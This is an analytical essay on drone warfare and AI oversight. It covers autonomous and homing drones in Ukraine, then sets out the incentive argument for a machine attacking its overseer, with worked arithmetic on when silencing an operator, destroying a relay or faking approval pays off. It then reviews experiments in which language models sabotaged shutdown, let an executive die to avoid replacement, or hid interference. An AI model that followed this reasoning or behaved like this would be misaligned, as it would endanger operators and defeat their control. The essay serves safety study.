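Most of this hunting depends on people who find a crew and then send a weapon, but some weapons can do part of the finding themselves. Watling describes *powered bombs*, cheap one-way drones that nobody actively pilots, some of which navigate by detecting their target's emissions. When the target is a crew, the weapon steers towards the crew's transmitter.

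A seeker of this kind recognises features of a signal, such as its frequency and timing, but these do not identify the army transmitting it. The German T-5 torpedo, which homed on sound, had the same weakness. In Ukraine the two sides' radios may also be similar. The Kyiv Independent reports that other buyers of Chinese drone parts have had to wait behind a backlog of Russian orders, so opposing crews probably use some of the same components. A weapon set to home on a common type of control signal could attack its own side's control stations, including the one that launched it, because it would usually have to fly over friendly transmitters before reaching hostile ones.

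The launching side can keep the seeker switched off until the weapon has crossed the front, or give it a list of friendly signals to ignore. The list needs constant updating because crews change frequencies to escape jamming, and armies already struggle to keep track of their own emissions. According to Watling, jamming an enemy's drones also degrades friendly ones, and units sometimes have to coordinate jamming down to the level of a single platoon. Ordering friendly stations to stop transmitting while the weapon passes would protect them, but would leave their own drones without pilot control.

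If a weapon of this kind strayed, a nearby control station could try to stop it only by sending an abort order, assuming the weapon could receive one. That transmission might give the seeker a signal to follow.

For now, this probably endangers crews less than human-piloted drones do. The Ukrainian units Watling interviewed thought powered bombs in general had a low success rate and were easy to intercept. Better seekers would increase the threat to both enemy and friendly crews unless methods for telling them apart also improved.

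### Ways to protect the crew

The simplest protection is to put the antenna somewhere else and run a cable to it, so that an enemy who traces the signal finds a mast instead of a person. This takes longer to set up and weakens the signal, and someone has to go outside when the antenna breaks. That may happen often, since the Alfa unit's figures for July include about four antennas and communications nodes for every drone crew, although many of the nodes may have had nothing to do with drones.

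A relay lets the crew operate from farther away. The crew can sit behind a hill and send a weak signal to a relay above it, which sends a stronger one to the drone. Watling notes that reconnaissance drones can carry relays and that larger bomber drones can deliver them. But the relay also transmits, so the enemy can find it, and if it fails, every drone that depends on it loses contact, as the patrol robot would if its single router failed. If the relay is aboard a drone, another crew has to launch and recover it.

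Fibre-optic drones replace the radio link with a thin glass fibre that unwinds as they fly. Orders and video travel along the fibre as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace. *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* (Kulish, 2026) recounts how Russian crews used these drones to cut Ukraine's main supply route in the Kursk region. One such drone reached the centre of Kharkiv on 1 December 2026. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the flight to the length of the spool. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers have fitted it to the Molniya-2, a cheaper type of drone, to strike at longer distances.

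Watling says that the enemy can also detect and strike pilots who use fibre. The drone still takes off near someone, and the crew still needs supplies. But fibre is unusual among the stronger protections because the pilot keeps a clear picture and can turn the drone away until the last moment, provided that the cable holds.

Another option is to move the pilot far from the fighting. Earlier Shahed drones followed planned routes to fixed targets, but according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025), a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that Russia had begun to use operator-controlled Shaheds, which communicate through antennas in occupied Ukraine. Controlling a drone this way can keep the pilot far from both the antenna and the target, but the signal must pass through more equipment, which can add delay. An FPV pilot chasing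 a vehicle cannot tolerate the delay that is acceptable for a large drone flying towards a building.

How much distance protects operators also depends on how far the enemy can strike. Dowling, in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia’s Drone Centralization*, puts the edge of the "kill zone", where movement is most dangerous, at up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact, but Ukraine has struck much deeper. It said in November 2026 that it had hit four Russian drone control posts in one day, and Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*, reports that one was inside Russia, in Bryansk Oblast. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Wipes Out Base of Russia’s Elite Rubicon Drone Unit* reports a Ukrainian claim that a strike on a base in occupied Berdyansk killed up to 100 operators. If the claim is even roughly right, gathering crews in the rear for training created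 a larger target than any single launch site.

Autonomy can replace all or part of the control link. In partial autonomy, which operators call *pixel lock*, the pilot selects a target on the screen and the drone's software steers the last stretch, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the signal. Pilots have not been enthusiastic, and one Ukrainian commander told Watling that his pilots would never use it while they still had video, because it made them much less effective against most targets. It worked better on objects with a regular outline, such as air defence systems, other drones and antennas, so the equipment that exposes a crew to radio tracking is among the easier targets for software to recognise.

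### A drone with no antenna

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian experts, officials and forensic investigators told The New York Times that the wreckage contained a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for communicating with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

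The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station. Terrain images stored in the computer could keep it on course. Near its destination, the software chose the final target by looking for objects it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, the drone crashed into a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks.

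This account comes from one side of the war, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The lack of an antenna would be weak evidence on its own because an explosion can destroy one. But some drones of this kind failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage without antennas before the July attack. Combined with the radio silence of the whole group, these findings make a good case that the drone had no control link.

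With a fully autonomous drone, an enemy has no control signal to trace or jam, and the crew can leave as soon as the drone is in the air instead of staying until it hits something. The crew still has to visit a launch site, and an observer may still see the takeoff. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the computer costs a few hundred dollars and is available through resale markets, although Nvidia does not sell it in Russia.

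The drawback is that nobody oversees the drone after launch. The crew cannot approve or veto the final target. If people gather beside the tanks, or a commander discovers that the coordinates are wrong, nobody can relay this to the drone. The crew would also be unable to stop the drone if it turned back towards them, as *Tang*'s circling torpedo did. Removing the link reduces the danger from enemies who track radio signals, but increases the danger from faults and misidentification for everyone near the flight path.

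A control link lets an operator call off an attack, but this only helps if the operator wants to. A link might not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia. Someone had apparently chosen a gas station as the destination, and a pilot with a working camera might have steered around the wall and hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people. Kulish reports that a Ukrainian air defence officer described the recent FPV attacks on Kharkiv as a kind of exam for Russian drone groups, in which they hunt civilians. If the officer is right, those crews could see their victims and attacked anyway.

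Designers could also give a drone a receiver but no transmitter. The drone would then give off no signal of its own, and its crew would need to transmit only when stopping it. Without video, though, the crew would need another way to learn that they should stop it, and an enemy could jam the order or try to forge one. This design would suit a commander with observers near the target better than a crew working alone.

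Defenders of such weapons can reply that people still make the important decisions by choosing whether to launch, where to send the drone and what type of object it should attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, disputes the related legal position that operators who deploy a system remain responsible for what follows. He argues that the operators in Zaporizhzhia selected "a target category, not a victim", while international criminal law focuses on human intent tied to a specific attack. He adds that when a drone flies without contact behind enemy lines, its operators may be unable to establish, even afterwards, what it saw or targeted.

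The reply is fairly convincing about responsibility. Sending an explosive drone to a gas station in a city is a human decision with foreseeable victims, and the software's choice between one tank and another does not excuse it. The reply is weaker about control, because people deciding before launch cannot respond to what happens afterward. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, but a shell is in the air only briefly and lands roughly where they aimed it. A drone that flies longer and then selects an object allows more time for the scene to change and has more ways to choose wrongly. These problems matter less where nearly everything in the chosen area is a military target, as may have been true of the field near Bakhmut where an autonomous Ukrainian swarm killed at least two soldiers about two years earlier.

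The computer on the drone used in the July strike was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its stored images and examine the code that defined its targets. The crew that launched the drone received no video or signal from it after takeoff, and may know less than the Ukrainians about how it came to hit that wall.

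## The argument that a machine could gain by attacking its overseer

In May 2023, a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator to score more points, but nobody had run such a simulation. The reasoning in the story is about fifteen years older than the story, and it could still be right about some machines.

### The story and its correction

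Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that attacked its operator at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on 23 and 24 May. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* reproduces the society's report of the talk. In his account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final "go" or "no-go". It earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission to strike a site the drone had correctly identified. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

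On 2 June the society published a correction. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed ...* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated the original claim false. An Air Force spokesperson gave the same denial to Full Fact, which could not find out who had devised the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023).

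The War Zone pointed out that Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Hamilton, who led the operations group at Eglin, was well placed to know about such a test, and he also denied that it took place. He had a motive to play down an embarrassing story, but Full Fact found no evidence for the original version.

Hamilton withdrew his account of the simulation but still called the result a "plausible outcome". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the scenario could not have happened as Hamilton described it (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled ...*, 2023). Neither cited a test, so their disagreement is about the argument.

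The story also has a gap. A human "go" sounds like permission the drone needed before firing. If so, the drone would gain nothing by killing the one person who could approve its shots, and it would need a "go" to fire at that person. The War Zone asked whether the drone was supposed to be able to rewrite its own parameters. The story makes more sense if the drone could fire unless a human vetoed the shot, and a separate mechanism prevented it from ignoring a "no-go" it received.

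### Chess robots, detonators and stop buttons

At a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, answered in his own talk that even chess robots could be harmful (Self-Aware Systems, *The Basic AI Drives*, 2009). In the accompanying paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all advanced systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. Philosophers now use the term *instrumental convergence* for the general idea that systems with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful.

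The early chess robot resisted being switched off, and a later version also endangers its maker. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, reasoned that if the robot expected the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it would develop the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist". Murder would not lower a score that counts only chess wins. Hamilton's story is very similar, but it involves a radio instead of a power cable.

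Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) describes a similar standoff, in which someone keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of trouble. Armstrong noted that the system could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator "or the human who will press the button".

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, framed the standoff as a mathematical problem. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They say it is easy to program a simple machine to stop when someone presses a button, but harder once a system is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, manipulating its programmers or physically preventing them from pressing the button. Riedl (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, calls this the "big red button problem" for systems that learn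 by trial and error, and describes it as theoretically possible if the system has good enough sensors and moving parts.

Unlike the chess robot, Hamilton's drone faces no attempt to switch it off; its operator only refuses some of its targets. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) covers both cases by defining a veto as the power to modify, cap, suspend or terminate what a system is pursuing. Because this definition doesn't require the system to protect its own survival, it avoids a well-known criticism from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Clark cites. Gallow concluded that we should not give better than even odds to an agent choosing what promotes its own survival. A drone that explodes on its target has no survival to protect, but it could still score more by silencing someone who might call it off.

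### The arithmetic of a veto

An attack on an overseer or a control link makes sense for a machine if six conditions hold:

1. The system chooses the actions that maximise a score.
2. The overseer sometimes blocks an action that would score.
3. The system can represent that fact.
4. It can reach the overseer or part of the link.
5. The attack costs less than it gains.
6. Nothing else forbids the attack.

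Suppose, using invented numbers, that each missile site is worth 10 points, the operator vetoes 30% of them, and attacking either the operator or the tower loses the drone 1 point in time and ammunition. Under a veto arrangement, an obedient drone destroys 70% of the sites and averages 7 points per site. If it first kills the operator or destroys the tower, no veto arrives, so it scores 10 minus 1, or 9. The drone gains only from the sites that the operator would have vetoed.

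The gain shrinks if the operator refuses fewer targets. At a veto rate of *v*, obedience yields 10 × (1 − *v*), while an attack yields 9 whatever the rate. The two are equal at a veto rate of 10%. More generally, an attack yields more than obedience when the veto rate multiplied by the value of a target exceeds the value lost by attacking. The operators who use their veto most are therefore in the most danger. This drone would gain by attacking an operator who refuses one site in five, but not one who refuses one in twenty.

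The break-even rate also depends on how long an attack stops the operator from vetoing. If one strike on the tower prevents vetoes for ten sites, the drone loses 1 point to protect 100, and the break-even rate falls to 1%. If the drone can predict a veto, perhaps because the operator has asked for a second look at the picture, it can attack only on those occasions. Each attack then loses 1 point to protect 10, so the drone gains however rare vetoes are, and there is no break-even rate.

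Hamilton's fictional trainers added a penalty for harming the operator. If the penalty is 100 points, killing the operator yields −91, far worse than obeying, but attacking the tower still yields 9.

The penalty does not fully protect the operator either, because the drone can still score more by accepting a small risk of harming them. If there is a 1% chance that the operator is under the tower when it falls, the expected penalty is 1 point and the attack still yields 8, more than the 7 for obeying. The attack loses its advantage only when the chance of harm reaches 2%.

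The trainers could also penalize attacking the tower, and then attacking relays, cutting cables and flying behind hills. Soares and colleagues consider this approach generally unsatisfactory, because a penalty leaves the incentive in place and leads the system to search for whatever the designers forgot to penalize. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Giving no reward for vetoed sites wouldn't help either, because an operator who has been silenced can't veto any.

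Rewarding the drone for obeying can also go wrong. Soares and colleagues proved that their model system will give up points to prevent a press of its stop button if stopping is worth too little on its score, and to cause a press if stopping is worth too much. In the drone example, attacking the tower yields a higher score until an obeyed veto earns about 6.7 points. Above roughly 11.4 points, the drone gains by giving up 1 point to provoke a veto, for instance by aiming at something the operator is certain to refuse, such as the operator's own position. A reward of 10 makes a veto worth as much as a destroyed site, and Armstrong proposed writing this sort of balance into an AI system's score.

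### What changes under permission

Now suppose the drone may fire only if the operator approves, and the operator approves the same 70% of sites. Waiting for approval yields 7 points. Destroying the tower loses the drone 1 point and prevents it from receiving approval, so the total is −1.

| Action | Veto arrangement | Veto, with a penalty of 100 for harming the operator | Permission arrangement, no penalty |
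|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kill the operator | 9 | −91 | −1 |
| Destroy the tower | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Fake an approval at a cost of 1 | Not needed | Not needed | 9 |

Requiring permission removes the reason to silence the operator without needing a list of forbidden attacks. But it leaves an incentive to obtain or fake approval. If forging approval deducts 1 point, the drone nets 9, the same as for a tower attack under a veto. The drone could also mislead the operator with a doctored picture. If sending one deducts 1 point, doing so raises the drone's expected score when it increases the approval rate from 70% to more than 80%. Such deception leaves the operator unhurt but does not protect the people near the target. A machine within reach of its operator could also threaten them to get approval.

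The operator's protection depends on the machine having no more lenient operator to ask. Suppose a backup operator takes over when the first one goes silent, and approves 90% of sites. With no penalty for harm, the machine gets 9 minus 1, or 8, by killing the stricter first operator, which is more than it gets by waiting. Armies need backup operators, so a permission arrangement may still need a separate safeguard against attacks on the first operator.

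After approving an attack, the operator has only a veto: they can call the drone back before impact, but if they do nothing, the attack continues. If operators recall more than one approved drone in ten, the original calculation applies to this part of the flight. Requiring a second approval just before impact would shorten the period of exposure, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link.

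### Objections to the six conditions

The argument assumes that the system will do whatever earns the highest score. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that defenders of instrumental convergence move too quickly from claiming that an action would help an agent reach its goal to claiming that the agent will take it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An artificial agent may likewise have several goals that restrain one another.

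A weapon trained only to destroy missile sites would have no such second goal unless its designers added one. Thorstad's objection is stronger for language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can weigh other considerations against a badly stated goal, but weaker evidence of what it would do when controlling a machine.

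Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, raised a more practical doubt in DefenseScoop's article. He said that systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error guided by rewards, do surprising things, but rarely because they have reached some higher understanding and turned on their controller. More often, he said, they follow directions literally or exploit a flaw in the reward. One program learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

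The Tetris example supports Hamilton's story better than Scharre suggests. The program did not need great insight to find that it could not lose a paused game. A drone in training could likewise find that it scores more on flights where the tower is destroyed early. But it could learn this only in a simulator where the tower can be hit and hitting it stops the vetoes. Many simulators would presumably leave the tower out or include it only as scenery.

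Another objection, from *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, is that when people ask a system to stop, the request is a credible signal that continuing may turn out badly. A system that took this into account might prefer to stop. In the drone example, attacking the operator loses 1 point and gains the 30% of sites that the operator would have refused, so it raises the drone's score only if those sites are worth more than about 3.3 points each. If some of them are actually friendly batteries worth −100, attacking the operator could be disastrous for the drone's own score.

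Clark accepts this limit. His argument applies to a *settled* system, one that assigns no value to its overseers' corrections of its goal or its mistakes. Hamilton's drone is settled because it earns points for every missile site it destroys, whether or not the strike was approved. A better scoring rule would make some vetoes useful to the drone, but probably not all. Clark notes that overseers also intervene because of liability, precaution and political pressure, which may have nothing to do with whether the system was right.

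The argument fails for many existing programs because they have no representation of their overseers. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) criticises the idea that present goal-seeking programs would threaten anything in the way of their goals. A chess program, for example, searches only through legal moves, so its search cannot include attacking a person who might unplug it, and making it better at chess does not change this.

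Some searches, however, find solutions their designers did not have in mind. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a *genetic algorithm*, a search that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to produce an oscillator circuit. One design used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm had no concept of radio, but it was working with physical circuits that could receive radio signals. A robot that learns by acting in the real world could similarly find unplanned uses for its surroundings, but it would have to try them first, and people would probably notice the attempts.

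A drone with an incentive to avoid vetoes would normally interfere with its control link before attacking its operator. Distance protects many operators, since a drone with an hour of fuel cannot attack someone on another continent, but the nearest part of the link is always the drone's own receiver. Switching off the receiver, discarding a message or flying behind a hill would usually be easier than destroying a tower, and much easier than finding a person. This is probably the weakest part of Hamilton's story, because a drone capable of locating its operator should have found one of these easier options.

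Hardening the link could change that. If the software cannot disable the receiver, and a separate circuit obeys every stop order, attacking the operator may become the easiest way left for the machine to avoid being stopped. The War Zone suggested a remote kill switch isolated from the drone's other systems. This would be a sensible precaution, but it works best when the person holding the switch is also out of the drone's reach.

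Attacking an operator would also cost much more than 1 point in most real settings. If a failed attack grounds the drone and it scores nothing, the attack has to succeed more than 80% of the time to beat obedience. Clark uses a more general formula:

*net gain = q × recovered value − cost − p × extra loss*

Here *q* is the chance that the action works, and *p* is the chance that it provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. The extra loss is how much worse off the system is after that intervention than if it had complied.

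Clark compares AI systems with employees and companies, which also have someone above them who can interfere with their plans. They almost never remove that person, because they would probably fail and the punishment would be severe. But they do lobby, hide information and make themselves hard to replace. By analogy, overseers should expect manipulation long before violence. The comparison fits a one-way attack drone less well, since nothing that happens after impact can affect its score. Clark also points out that a system's dependence on people for power and repairs protects humanity more than it protects a few overseers, because killing the operators would not shut down the factory that makes the batteries.

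The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible, for example with a geofence. No number of points can outweigh a hard block, but a block covers only the actions that someone thought to block, and a rule against shooting the operator works only if the system recognises the operator. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". Reviewers would surely catch a drone that shot at its operator during a test, but one that flew behind hills slightly more often than necessary would be harder to catch.

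The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a formal version of the argument, set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or cause it to be pressed. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press. Most of the assumptions concern consistent preferences and planning. The most disputable is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of the results, which amounts to assuming that nothing forbids the attack.

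Thorstad replies that an agent with any respect for human wishes would care about tampering, at least after someone had asked it to stop. He compares such an agent to his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. But people have thousands of years of experience with dogs, and we don't yet know whether the restraint a new system learns in training will carry over to situations it has never met. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar prove a theorem suggesting that it often won't, but they assume that training leaves the system equally likely to have learned any goal that fits the training data. Thorstad rightly finds this implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake.

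Thorstad's reply is less reassuring for a single operator than for humanity. He is arguing against the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe, so he can rely on how extreme that outcome is. Blocking an operator's radio for ten seconds would require far less disregard for people, but it could get someone killed if it happened at a dangerous moment.

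### Which systems meet the conditions

The target recogniser on the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia could have mistaken its own crew for a target, but it could not have worked out that their absence would help it. The torpedoes, factory robots and GARC boats involved in earlier accidents could not have worked this out either.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning could meet more of the conditions. It learns from a score, and it may control something that can reach an antenna. Whether it can represent a veto depends on its training. If the simulator never included an operator who sometimes vetoes a strike, the controller could not have learned there that silencing the operator raises its score. Hamilton's scenario requires the designers to have simulated the operator, the tower and the effect of destroying each, while giving points for unapproved strikes. It would be strange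 for designers to build such a detailed simulator and score it so carelessly, although engineers have certainly built badly scored simulators.

Language models used as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, have the opposite profile. They can easily represent an overseer, a router and the connection between them, and a robot or a set of files can give them something to act on. Palisade's robot-dog demonstration, in which a model changed the code behind its shutdown button, showed these abilities on a small scale. It is much less clear that such models maximise any single score, or that they would ignore what else they have learned about hurting people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, treats instrumental convergence as a claim that holds only under certain conditions. It adds that recent philosophical criticisms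 "do not dissolve the safety concern" but do change what the evidence has to show.

The systems most likely to maximise one simple score currently tend to have little information about their overseers, while those with the most tend to have other goals as well. A designer could combine the two by using a language model to interpret the battlefield and a separate planner to choose the plan that destroys the most targets. The planner would then have a detailed description of the tower and no reason to leave it standing unless the language model rejected the plan or someone had added a rule protecting the tower.

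A milder version could arise in ordinary software. Suppose a company trains a route planner on records of past drone flights and scores it by how many flights reach their destination. Operators recall some flights, but recall orders often fail to get through in deep valleys, so flights through valleys finish more often. The planner could learn to prefer valleys without any representation of an operator, a radio or an order. The company would see a higher completion rate, but its operators would be able to stop fewer and fewer of their drones.

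## Experiments on AI systems that act against a shutdown or an overseer

The incentive argument predicts how a machine that meets certain conditions would behave. Since at least 2024, researchers have tested how language models respond when someone tries to stop, replace or restrict them. Most of these experiments run in text or simulation, and the models act mainly on files and messages.

### The robot dog and its button

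In the robot-dog experiment that Palisade Research published on 12 February 2026, a language model acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The model saw the room through the dog's camera. The shutdown button took effect only on the robot's next action, so the model had a moment to respond after seeing a person press it. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the rate in simulation fell to 2 in 100, Palisade Research reported on social media.

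Ten physical trials are too few to show whether the real dog resisted less often than the simulated one. Resistance in three of ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. If the true rate were 2%, about four in five sets of ten trials would show no resistance.

Palisade Research's summary mentions no trial in which the dog blocked, pushed or chased the person. But the design gave the model little reason to do so, because by the time it reacted, the person had already pressed the button. The experiment cannot show what a model would do if it saw someone walking towards the button.

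The button also worked through software that the model could edit, and did. If the button had cut power to the motors directly, changing the code would not have prevented the shutdown. The result therefore depends partly on where the designers put the stop mechanism, and an engineer can change that placement more easily than the model's behaviour.

### Thirteen models and a dispute about instructions

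Palisade had already run a much larger experiment without a robot. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked through simple problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down, so a model that allowed the shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

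Several leading models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Some did so up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to interfere with the mechanism. The models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This is a problem for robot makers, who would naturally put a permanent rule about stopping in the system prompt.

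Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models were confused about priorities, since the user had told them both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible. The team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each set of instructions. The model complied immediately in 7% of runs when the instructions gave no warning of a shutdown, in 84% when they said that a shutdown might come and that the model must comply, and in 100% when they also said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

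Gemini still complied with the shutdown in every run when the researchers told it that they would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions. All three models complied every time in another version, where the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers.

The 7% figure makes Gemini look worse than it was, because Google DeepMind counted as non-compliance any response other than immediately asking for the next problem, including attempts to save work or submit early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

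Palisade and Google DeepMind both found that clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance, but only Google DeepMind's instructions eliminated it. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well when Google DeepMind's researchers tried them in their own test, so the wording probably explains much of the disagreement. A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, also suggests that the wording matters. In it, o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions (Palisade's own figure was 23.4%) and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

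Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is strong evidence that the true rate is low, but the rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a robot that people stop ten times a day would resist about once a month. Google DeepMind's researchers did not claim their wording would work everywhere, and said resistance might return in a modified test.

One commenter on their post objected that the model may still have recognised that resisting shutdown would help it finish the task, but put the explicit instruction first. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a model that is only following instructions and trying to finish its current task. If so, the test gives no extra reason to infer a general tendency towards self-preservation.

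The researcher is probably right about this test, but the commenter's point matters more to someone standing beside a robot, because a model that disables a stop button to finish its patrol is as dangerous as one that does so to survive. The cause still affects the choice of remedy. If the problem is unclear priorities, an operator can fix much of it by stating that stopping comes first.

Some of the resistance may have come from treating the test as a puzzle. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance warning, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the warning, the share was 89%, though there were fewer non-compliant runs. These runs are poor evidence of how the model would respond to a real shutdown, although an operator would also need the model to recognise when a shutdown is real.

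### The executive in the server room

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) included a fictional scenario in which a model could avoid replacement by letting a person die. Salib (2025) describes the study in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. The researchers told each of 16 models that it was an autonomous email agent at a company. In the lethal scenario, the model also monitored emergency alerts and could cancel any that seemed unimportant. An executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with falling oxygen, and the automatic call for help went through the model.

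On average, the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

The executive could shut the model down, so cancelling the alert to get rid of the executive is an action directed at an overseer. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to the lethal part of the drone story, although it took place entirely in text. The model could kill the executive without a body because the room was already dangerous and the model only had to block the rescue. The nearest equivalent for a patrol robot would be failing to report that its operator had collapsed in the corridor.

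DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning supports this reading, since it included the point that stopping the alert would prevent the executive from carrying out the replacement. But Salib cautions that such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. The control runs, which had no threat of replacement, are better evidence. In them, the models did not blackmail anyone, and one model leaked confidential information in only one of a hundred samples. These controls covered the blackmail and espionage scenarios, so they support the lethal result only indirectly.

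The researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few options. Some versions included emails showing that colleagues had already failed to talk the executive out of the plan, and Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion before blackmail. Anthropic also acknowledged that models might realise a scenario was invented, which seems especially likely for the one with an airless server room. When the researchers asked the models to consider whether they were in a test, those that suspected one behaved better, so suspicion does not obviously explain the high rates. However, a 60% rate in a scenario built around one harmful choice is weak evidence of how often a deployed system would make that choice.

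*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude 4 misbehaved partly because it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the kind of AI character common in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The paper also reports that nearly all of Claude 4's training to avoid harm consisted of conversations without *tools*, the functions a model uses to send emails, run programs or move a robot. The model therefore had little training for situations in which it could commit harmful acts rather than just talk about them.

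Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) write that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also looked for new failures in newer models from several companies. In one fictional scenario, a project leader overruled an AI agent's objections to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, though all ten sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures and developed this one partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

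### Ordinary orders to stop

Most real stop orders are much less dramatic. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop partway through recordings of AI agents doing software work. It ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved a formal version of the incentive argument, co-wrote the paper.

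An attacker could forge a stop request sent as plain text, so Biyani and colleagues let the models check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. With this check available, models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during bug fixes, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

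The researchers had also run a smaller test without the signature check. In some of those runs, they planted a fake stop request in a file or database result that the model read while working. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Genuine requests not followed, without check | Genuine requests not followed, with check | Planted requests obeyed, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
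| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
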